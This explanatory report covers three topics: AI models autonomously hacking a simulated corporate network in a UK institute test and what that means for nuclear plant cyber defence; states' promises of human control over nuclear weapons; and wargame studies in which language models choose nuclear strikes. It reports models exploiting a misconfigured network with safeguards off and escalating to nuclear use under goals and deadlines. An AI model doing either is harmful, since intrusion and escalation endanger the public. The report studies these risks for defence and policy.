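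Despite its name, Zero Energy does not represent a power company. It simulates the office network of an invented firm that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research areas. The models had to gain administrator control of the research area, starting from one machine and with no passwords. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

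| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to last much longer.

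Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The network was also smaller than most company networks, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems they should have had to work towards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute regards this as equivalent to starting with a foothold inside the network, and it plans to test outside and inside starts separately.

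The setup error weakens the result as evidence that the models can break in from the internet. It matters less to designers of a nuclear plant's defences, who should assume that an attacker will eventually get into the office network. Security specialists had helped to build this network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed its design, but it still contained an error that the models could use, as others did with badly configured sandboxes at Anthropic. A plant's defences could contain similar mistakes.

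The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours, which gives an alert security team time to notice something. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports separate tests by the security company Irregular, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with the Zero Energy result unless the two teams meant different things by "hardened" or gave the model different amounts of time and access. Either way, plants have good reason to pay people to monitor their networks.

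None of these results involved a reactor. The institute's closest test is Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed it, but CyberScoop reported that the model got stuck in the office part of the network, before reaching the control equipment. A newer version passed in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A plant therefore has to rely on keeping models from reaching its control equipment, because it would be unwise to assume the equipment is too unusual for them to attack.

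### Zones and one-way links

Nuclear plants divide their computers into *zones* according to the harm an attacker could do in each. Office computers are in an outer zone, systems that monitor the plant are further in, and safety and control systems are in the innermost zone. Every connection between zones passes through a device that checks or restricts it, so an attacker who controls one zone still has to get past that device to reach the next.

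There is some evidence that zones stop AI attackers too. In an Anthropic test, a model gained administrator access to a deliberately exposed machine and extracted passwords or similar credentials from it, but could not move to any other protected system. *AI attacker blocked by microsegmentation in Anthropic test* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports this from an account by Zero Networks, which sells the kind of segmentation tested. A single success described by the seller is weak evidence, though it is what engineers would expect.

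A firewall between zones is software, so people can get its settings wrong and a model can find flaws in it. For the most important boundaries, plants can use a *data diode*, a device that physically allows data to flow only one way. In a typical design, an optical fibre connects a light source on the inner side to a light sensor on the outer side. The inner side has no sensor, so it can't receive anything an attacker sends from outside. Office staff can still see the reactor's temperature. A weapons laboratory would point the diode the other way to keep secrets from leaking, so that data could enter but not leave.

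The Zero Energy result does not imply that an AI model could use the internet to switch off safety systems that sit behind such a link or have no network connection. The models in that test found routes through a network, and no such route reaches these systems. This is the best reason not to read the test as a forecast of a reactor accident.

Attackers can still reach systems that are isolated from outside networks. People carry data across the air gap when they install updates or plug in a maintenance laptop. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz despite its isolation, probably on removable drives, and damaged centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Suppliers can also deliver equipment that is already compromised. An AI model could help prepare such an attack, but someone would still need physical access or an unwitting carrier.

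The office network also holds details of guards and transport that would help a thief or saboteur, and at a fuel facility an intruder might alter the records of nuclear material to hide a theft. A one-way link does not protect any of this information. The Zero Energy result applies here fairly directly, since the models were in a position to do something close to stealing sensitive research from an office network.

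AI tools add another route for attack. The advisory version of the pump tool runs on the office side, where an attacker could alter it or corrupt the data it learns from. It cannot send commands to a pump, but it can report that a failing pump is healthy. If an engineer believes the report and acts on it, the error crosses the gap. Plants can reduce this danger by keeping an independent alarm on every important machine and never canceling an inspection on the AI's advice alone.

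### The American cyber rule for reactors

The NRC's cybersecurity rule for power reactors, 10 CFR 73.54, dates from 2009. Six years earlier, the Slammer worm had got into the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection and disabled a safety display for nearly five hours. The reactor was shut down at the time. The rule requires the operator to:

1. Identify the digital systems that support safety, security or emergency response, along with other equipment whose compromise could affect those functions.
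2. Protect them, with "high assurance", against cyberattacks up to and including those in the *design basis threat*, the NRC's description of the attacker that a plant must be able to resist.
3. Set up several layers of defence, so that staff can detect an attack, respond to it and recover.
4. Evaluate every change to a protected system before making it.
5. Write all this into a plan, which the NRC reviews and approves.

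The rule does not mention data diodes, but NRC guidance describes an acceptable design in which data can only flow outwards from the two innermost levels. In the pump example, the advisory tool could stay outside those levels. If it took control of pumps whose failure can shut down the reactor, it would probably count as a protected system. The plant could then no longer run it in a supplier's cloud, and staff would have to check each update and bring it in by hand.

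The rule sets goals and leaves the methods open, so it does not need rewriting each time attackers get a new tool. Its weak point against AI is the design basis threat. The NRC keeps the details secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it now includes an attacker with a model like Astra. Under another rule, 10 CFR 50.13, operators do not have to design their plants against attacks by an enemy of the United States, such as a hostile government, because defending against those attacks is the U.S. government's job. This division of responsibility made more sense when only governments could afford months of expert hacking. At $168 a run, a small group could try to break into the office network of every nuclear operator in the country.

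The rule also excludes fuel facilities, which fall under more general security requirements even though some hold weapons-usable material. The 2024 paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC explicitly excludes AI-assisted intrusion. A plant that installs an AI tool therefore has to combine AI guidance that does not cover AI attackers with a cyber rule written before AI tools and AI attackers existed in their present form.

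So far AI seems to have made ordinary attacks faster and cheaper more than it has created new kinds. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses that the attackers exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Known flaws can stay open for a long time at nuclear plants, which often wait for a refuelling shutdown, every 18 to 24 months, before they change important systems. Physical separation protects plants while they wait, and it becomes more valuable as models get quicker at exploiting known flaws.

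Some developers of small reactors want to run them remotely with few staff on site, which would require sending commands into the plant from outside. Before a regulator allows that, it should commission a test like Zero Energy on a replica of the plant's own network. The test should include real control equipment, a one-way link in some runs and a two-way link in others, and a security team trying to catch the model.

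## Human control of nuclear weapons: what states have promised and what can be checked

A regulator can ask how a nuclear power plant's software works and refuse a change to it, but no outside body has that power over a state's nuclear command system. Other governments depend mostly on what the state's leaders promise. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons.

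States' promises sound alike but differ in scope. Some apply only to a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons. Others also apply to the warnings and advice that reach the leader beforehand, or to the orders that go out afterwards.

### What each state has promised

In 2021 a commission advising the US government on AI recommended that nuclear-armed states affirm that only people can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Pentagon officials at first found the suggestion "weird". He thinks the idea got into the 2022 review of American nuclear policy almost because officials had more important things to argue about.

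In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised, in a joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), that people would stay in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. The treaty recognises these three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. The United States then spent a couple of years seeking a similar statement from China. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, then the senior arms control official on the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that this statement was simpler and "less expansive" than the 2022 commitment. He would not call it an agreement and described it as a sentence that both governments included in their accounts of the meeting.

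The table compares these texts with later ones, using the wording collected in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. No state has published a detailed interpretation of its promise, so the last two columns give only a plain reading of the words.

| Source | What people are to control | Warnings and advice? | Carrying out the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
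| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Yes, if critical | Yes, if critical |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | No |
| US defense act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | "Execution of decisions by the President" | No | Yes |
| China, white paper, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | Unclear | Probably |
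| India, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Unclear |
| US, report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "Informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes | Yes |
| Russia, report to the NPT conference, 2026 | People play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution | "Nuclear weapons employment decisions" | No | No |

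France's 2026 report refers to the 2022 commitment. Pakistan's position is stronger than its row in the table shows, because in 2024 it also endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a summit on military AI in South Korea. The blueprint repeats the broad wording of the 2022 statement. China and India did not endorse it.

Two of the later texts may be steps backwards. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, points out that the Chinese white paper went back to a phrase China had used at the UN in 2021, "relevant weapon systems", and did not single out nuclear ones. The phrase presumably includes nuclear weapons, and it covers whole systems, whereas the 2024 statement covers one decision. But China could easily have repeated the 2024 statement, its clearest promise, if it had wanted to. In 2022 the United States promised a human in the loop for "all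 actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions, but its 2026 text left those four words out. The change may have been made only for brevity, but read strictly, the new text no longer requires a person at every critical step and would allow a process with one person somewhere in it.

### How much "the decision to use" leaves out

The president's decision is only one step in the American response to a missile attack. A promise about "the decision to use" covers only that step, so a state could automate every step before and after it without breaking the promise.

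If a state replaced the officers who check a warning with an AI system that assesses it in two seconds, this would be compatible with what Biden and Xi affirmed, since the president would still decide. It would break the 2022 commitment, because confirming an attack is surely "critical to informing" the decision. If the state instead kept one officer to read the AI's assessment aloud to the president, it could claim that a human is involved. The officer's control would depend on having the time, information and authority to disagree, and on resisting automation bias. Su and colleagues found that no state had fully specified which actions the broader wording keeps under human control.

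The standard definition of a human in the loop, which the Pentagon wrote in 2012 for weapons that attack targets, is little help for warning systems because they have no target to authorize. Infrared satellites already rely on computers to detect launches. McGuire thinks it is "profoundly wrong" to read the American policy as a ban on AI in nuclear command systems, and expects AI to be very useful for detection. The broad wording must therefore allow some automation of warnings, but no state has published how much.

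Vaddi describes a future war in which the president approves a broad option, such as destroying an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and attack the targets without further approval. No American nuclear weapon works this way now. If one did, a person would still decide to use it, but nobody would choose when and where each warhead detonated.

Section 1638 deals with this more directly than the other texts. Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in executing the president's nuclear decisions. In Vaddi's reading, this may require every commander who passes on or carries out an order to act in person, which would go further than the 2022 statement. However, the section does not require human control of warnings or advice, and Congress encouraged using AI to combine sensor data and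 intelligence. The section is also a statement of policy, which a later Congress could change.

The United States promises human "control" for nuclear use but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional force. Weapons that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, such as some bombers, fall under both standards. In a war, an enemy could not tell which standard applied to an approaching aircraft.

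### Russia's objection to undefined terms

In a December 2024 comment on a UN resolution about military AI, Russia called human control an important constraint. But it opposed using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define it. It rejected several other terms for the same reason, including "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". Russia also wanted states to remain free to choose among several ways of exercising control.

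The complaint about definitions is accurate, because two states can sign the same sentence and build very different systems. One might think "meaningful" control means an officer studying the evidence for five minutes, while the other thinks it means an officer who can press a cancel button. Each might later accuse the other of cheating.

The terms Russia rejects can be useful even without a legal definition. The laws of war already require "feasible" precautions to protect civilians, and states have gradually given that word content through military manuals and practice. Some of the terms Russia rejects also have technical meanings. Nuclear engineers specify the reliability of a reactor's protection system as a maximum rate of failure, and states could do the same for a warning system without waiting for a legal definition. Russia itself promises that people play a "decisive role", a phrase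 that also has no legal definition.

Su and colleagues report that some observers suspect Russia of stalling to gain a military advantage. Russia may instead be undecided. In December 2024 the commander of its land-based nuclear missile force said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because Russia had not fully studied the technology even for routine tasks. His statement is reassuring for now, but it does not rule out such a change later.

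### Would any government hand over the decision?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that these promises require almost no sacrifice, because no leader would let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons anyway. In its view, this is why Biden and Xi agreed so easily. Elected politicians would not surrender the most important decision of their lives, and voters would punish them for proposing it. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the party leader, can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decision-making. There are also technical obstacles, such as the lack of any data on fighting a nuclear war and the risk that an enemy could fool the system with false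 inputs.

This argument is persuasive about leaders who are alive and able to give orders, but less so about what a leader would want to happen after being killed in a surprise attack. Soviet leaders disliked sharing power, yet the Soviet Union built a system for that case, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. The system watched for signs of a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer. A person still made the final decision, so Perimeter would arguably satisfy several of the promises in the table. McGuire attributes the system to Soviet and Russian doubts about whether their forces would carry out a launch order, and sees much less use for one in the United States. However, two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have publicly argued that the United States needs a similar system.

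Under a 2022 law, North Korea would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. This may refer to standing orders for officers rather than a launch by computer. But a state in which one person controls everything has the most reason to worry about that person's death, which weakens the claim that authoritarian leaders would never delegate the decision to launch.

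Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, raise the different possibility that a government might automate nuclear launch to make its threats more believable. Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike on any NATO country that intervenes. Carrying out the threat could bring a nuclear strike on Russia, so NATO has reason to think it is a bluff. But if a computer will launch the strike whenever NATO troops cross a certain line, the threat no longer depends on a Russian leader's willingness to carry it out. A driver in a game of chicken can gain a similar advantage by visibly throwing the steering wheel out the window.

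Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible in a survey experiment with members of the UK Parliament and the British public. Respondents considered a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear attacks on countries, including Britain, that came to its aid. The researchers varied how Russia would carry out the threat. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia would use automation to carry it out.

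The MPs' answers are valuable because MPs might have to debate such a crisis. But the House of Commons has only 650 members, so any survey of them is fairly small. If two groups had 50 MPs each, for example, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The public's answers are therefore a useful check, even though the public would not make the decision.

The experiment probably overstates how well the tactic would work, because the scenario tells respondents that the threat is automated. In a real crisis, Russia would have to convince NATO that the system existed, worked, and had no hidden off switch, and it could not easily prove any of this without revealing how to disable the system. The results also concern how the target of a threat reacts, so they are only indirect evidence that a government would risk building a system that could launch because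 of a sensor fault and provoke a retaliatory strike that destroys Moscow.

States still give up more by making these promises than AI Frontiers suggests. A state gives up little if it is satisfied with the present situation and confident that its forces would survive an attack, but more if it wants to coerce its neighbours or fears losing its leaders. Russia has been closer to both of the latter situations than the United States has, so a precise Russian promise would be worth more than another American one, yet Russia's is among the vaguest. The diplomatic record also suggests that promising took effort, since China took a couple of years to agree to one sentence and used a vaguer phrase a year later.

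### Why a promise about software is hard to check

Traditional nuclear arms control limits things that people can count. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, each side could watch the other's missile silos from space and conduct up to 18 inspections a year, including some to count the warheads on a missile. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Satellites cannot detect a program that has the authority to launch missiles. A state could keep it on a single drive, show inspectors a harmless version and load the real one after they left. Inspectors could partly prevent this by recording the program's *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. If the fingerprint matched on their next visit, the computer would hold the same software. But they would have to trust the computer that calculated the fingerprint, and they could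 not rule out a second computer elsewhere. If the program was a neural network, even with a full copy, inspectors would not know how it would behave in a crisis.

The greatest obstacle to verification is that a state has good reasons to refuse inspections even if it is keeping its promise. A rival that understood the state's command system well enough to confirm human control might also learn how to disable it in a surprise attack, so a refusal is poor evidence of cheating.

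Inspectors would also have to check how people behave. They could confirm that an officer has a button for rejecting an AI warning, but not that the officer would have the time and confidence to press it. A record of how often officers rejected deliberately false warnings in exercises would be much better evidence, but a military would be very reluctant to show it to an enemy.

It should be easier to demonstrate that a launch requires a particular human action than to prove that no AI system is involved anywhere. A state could show visitors a training copy of a launch control centre in which two people have to operate mechanical switches. This would give the visitors something specific to look for, and defectors or spies could later contradict what the state had shown, but it would not prove that every real centre works the same way. The phrase "positive human actions" in section 1638 would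 suit this kind of demonstration better than "human control" does.

### What states could exchange

Full verification is unlikely, so most proposals are for *confidence-building measures*. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) defines these as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, which may lower the risk of accidental escalation. They do not limit what either side can build.

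The simplest measure is to publish doctrine. India has publicly described its Nuclear Command Authority, in which only a political council can authorize nuclear use and an executive council provides information for the decision. Other states can then ask about the details, such as whether the executive council uses AI. A published doctrine can easily be incomplete or false, but it is useful over time because a government that drops a promise or weakens its wording gives outsiders an early sign that its policy may be changing. Outsiders can now ask whether the policies of China and the United States are changing.

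Regular reports would make such changes easier to spot. The American, Russian and French reports to the 2026 NPT conference each described human control in the country's own words. On a common form, states could report whether AI is used at each step from first detection to launch, what it does and which person can overrule it. They could provide most of this information without revealing technical details. The NPT is not well suited to this, however, because its review conferences normally take place only every five years, the 2026 one ended without an agreed document, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

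An audit examines a system more closely, but a nuclear-armed state would almost certainly use its own cleared staff. The state could then publish the audit's scope and date, and perhaps the number of faults it had corrected. A rival would have no strong reason to believe the results, so the audit would mainly benefit the state itself, which might find a dangerous fault in its system.

Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests a way to make such testing more comparable. Much military AI has commercial origins, so the standards and methods for testing it are already partly public, and two governments could refer to them in an agreement without describing their secret programmes. For example, they might agree to test any AI used in missile warning against the same published standard and tell each other when they had done so. Neither would know whether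 the other had run the tests, but engineers on both sides would at least be looking for the same faults.

The institute also plays down the worry that AI changes too quickly for agreements to keep up. It argues that military organisations absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would apply to capabilities that stay in flux for years, not months. This is plausible for a whole warning system, which takes years to build, but less so for a model inside it, because a software update could change the model's behaviour overnight while the organisation stayed the same. An agreement would therefore need to cover updates as well as new systems.

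Incident notification has a precedent in a 1971 agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar agreement for AI could cover a false alarm from a machine-learning system, or an autonomous cyber tool that entered the other side's networks by mistake. The state sending the notice would have to admit a weakness, but if it stayed silent, the other side might mistake the incident for an attack.

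### The American and Chinese talks

The most detailed recent proposals came out of unofficial talks that Brookings, a research organisation in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held since 2019. In September 2026 one American and one Chinese participant published their ideas in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises them:

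- Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.
- Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems autonomously.
- Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy, and a military hotline for AI incidents.

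The proposals on cyberattacks fill a gap in the existing promises, none of which clearly covers an AI tool that attacks another state's command system. A country whose warning network suddenly failed might have minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered an attack or had lost control of a program. A promise about launch decisions would not help it tell which had happened, even if the rival kept that promise. The proposed ban would be about as hard to verify as the existing promises, because investigators can rarely tell from an intrusion whether a person approved it.

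Jiang's proposal for a definition tries to solve the problem that Russia complains about. The unofficial talks have some record of solving such problems. Early on, the participants found that they lacked common definitions, so they wrote a glossary of AI terms, which they published in August 2024. Brookings (2025) says that the participants had also agreed on keeping humans in control of launch decisions before Biden and Xi endorsed the principle that November. American officials were working for the endorsement too, so this doesn't prove that the talks caused it, but the talks probably made it easier and cost very little.

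A hotline may be too slow to help in an automated exchange of cyberattacks, which could be over within minutes. AsiaOne cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023. According to Freeman, nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. For a hotline to be useful within minutes, both governments would have to authorize duty officers in advance to send and receive simple factual messages, such as "this program is ours and we are stopping it". The receiving side would still have to consider that the message might be a lie to buy time.

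Neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings and Tsinghua participants' proposals, but both have accepted part of the idea. When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where China uses "AI". In its account of the meeting, China also affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", which is broader and even less specific than the 2024 sentence.

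The dialogue had begun by 11 November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The incident channel was still in development a day later. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) says the channel will cover serious incidents with each country's most advanced models, and that the governments also plan to exchange practices for testing them. Such a channel might not cover a fault in a narrow AI tool inside a missile-warning centre, although that fault could be far more urgent than most chatbot incidents. The two governments could fix this by including warning and command systems in their definition of an incident.

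CNAS (2026), a Washington research organisation, recommended in May moving the discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts, who could establish what human control means in practice. The Chinese and American bureaucracies do not match well. China's foreign ministry has one arms control department that handles both AI and nuclear weapons, while in Washington the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other bodies share the subject. Stokes (2025), also of CNAS, suggested extending the 2024 statement to other nuclear powers and having officials work out how to implement and verify it. Extending the statement would probably be easier than implementing and verifying it, since most of those powers have already promised something similar. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on putting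 the principle of human control into practice or enforcing it.

### Action at the United Nations

Many states without nuclear weapons want the UN to take up the subject, because they would suffer from a nuclear war too. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Well over 100 states voted for it, and the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and this one has the least influence over the governments that run these systems.

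According to Su and colleagues, officials from some non-nuclear states also doubt the human control principle because they fear that a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear use could make it seem legitimate for humans to use nuclear weapons. In 2023, this concern led the United States to drop the sentence on nuclear weapons from a political declaration on military AI while seeking support for it. The worry is understandable from countries that want to abolish these weapons, but dropping the sentence did not reduce the number of weapons, and it lost an opportunity to get dozens of governments behind the same wording.

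The UN has moved further on autonomous weapons in general. A General Assembly resolution on these weapons drew support from 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November, governments at UN talks agreed to more talks but made no firm commitment to restrict these weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether any later rules will be legally binding.

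If governments agree on rules, the rules could cover a drone or torpedo that carries a nuclear warhead and chooses its own target. McGuire is sceptical of most red lines for autonomous weapons but would be comfortable with one against fully autonomous nuclear weapons, because they add little military value and a lot of risk. The rules would probably not cover software that interprets satellite data or writes a president's briefing, because such software is not a weapon.

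## AI advice in a nuclear crisis: what experiments show

A president who orders a nuclear strike after reading an AI-written briefing has kept every promise that a person will make the decision, but may not have been in control. One test of control is whether the president would have decided differently if the facts had been different. If the president cannot tell a correct briefing from a wrong one, the decision depends on the contents of the briefing rather than on whether any missiles are in the air.

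### One warning, from satellite to president

Consider again the ambiguous flash that a satellite picks up in a crisis, while the rival's forces are on alert. If AI tools process the warning on its way to the president, an error can enter at each stage:

| Stage | How an error can enter | What the next person may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Sunlight on clouds looks like a launch | The original image |
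| AI fusion | The software gives the alert too much weight | How little of the result came from the flash |
| Summary | A language model turns "possible" into "probable" or omits a radar report that found nothing | That any evidence pointed the other way |
| Recommendation | Every option assumes that the attack is real | The option of waiting |
| Decision | The president trusts a clear, confident text | – |

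The error is most likely to be hidden at the summary stage. An analyst with the image can see that it is ambiguous, but a president cannot ask about a radar report that the summary left out. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm partly because it showed only five missiles, far fewer than a real American attack would probably have involved. A fluent AI summary might have included a plausible reason for launching only five, such as a strike on the Soviet leadership.

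The chain can also mislead when each tool works properly. Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds of an attack were 1 to 10,000 before the alert and the flash. The flash is 100 times as likely with an attack as without one, and the alert is 20 times as likely. If the two are independent pieces of evidence, a fusion tool should multiply the odds by 2,000, which gives 1 to 5, or a 17% chance of attack. But the tool that writes the briefing also has the intelligence report about the alert. If it has no record that the fusion tool already counted the alert, it multiplies the odds by 20 again. The odds become 4 to 1, and the president reads that an attack is 80% likely.

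### Language models as national leaders

Researchers cannot test AI advice in a real nuclear crisis, so they have put language models in charge of invented countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios.

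GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons in the simulations. In the scenario that began without a conflict, 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, an average of 1.2 per simulation. A version of GPT-4 without training in safety or in following instructions averaged about 20. All these models are now several generations old, so the rates are only of historical interest.

Newer models gave more alarming results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, against each other and against copies of themselves. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the disputed area, in 20 of the 21 games. The exception seems to have been a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender,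 and no model chose any of them in roughly 650 moves.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two cases came from a rule that sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one, to represent a technical fault or an unauthorized act. In those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and a wider nuclear campaign, both already close to the top of the escalation scale.

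GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

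The game's rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Both sides lost forces in the fighting, but a leader who held back would usually lose territory.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found almost the opposite with different rules. AI players represented two countries in a bitter border dispute, and they set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The players avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, but they used nuclear weapons when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Each version was run only a few times, so the results give reason to doubt that models always escalate but are weak evidence that they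 usually show restraint.

### One model, four different answers

Two more studies included GPT-5.2, so its results can be compared across experiments. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to choose the last move in a contest where only their side had nuclear weapons. A launch would win immediately, nobody could retaliate, and the prompt said that the leadership expected to win. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios with real countries as the decision-makers. About half the scenarios concerned escalation. They asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

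| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country until a fixed date | Every game |
| Touchent | Advise on one final move that can win outright | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

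Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers on escalation. Payne's games averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45% of games of that length would include at least one. A model that looks safe on single questions could therefore be dangerous over a long crisis.

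Most of the difference must come from the goals, rules and deadlines. This makes it hard to certify a model as safe for crisis advice, because the result would apply only to the prompts tested. A general who asks a tool how to win by midnight, for example, would give it both an explicit goal and a deadline, the two conditions that preceded the most nuclear use.

Researchers disagree about why models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame training data, which contain much more writing on deterrence and coercion than on how crises calm down. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives matter and the model's disposition does not, though they say they did too few runs to settle the question. Touchent's results suggest that both matter. When the models had the same English instructions and the two sides were level, GPT-5.2 launched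 in all 30 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

Small changes of wording can also change whether a model launches, which makes it a poor guide to whether a strike is justified. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. When the English prompt also told it to do all its reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93%. When the English prompt told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%.

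A model can give different answers to the same question. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that allows some randomness, so a less random setting might reduce the variation, but it would not make the answers better. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

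The models' advice also varied by country. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with about 10% when advising the United States. This may reflect real differences in doctrine. But if an American warning tool relied on such a model to predict North Korean behaviour, an ambiguous launch would look more like an attack, and the officers reading the result might not know why.

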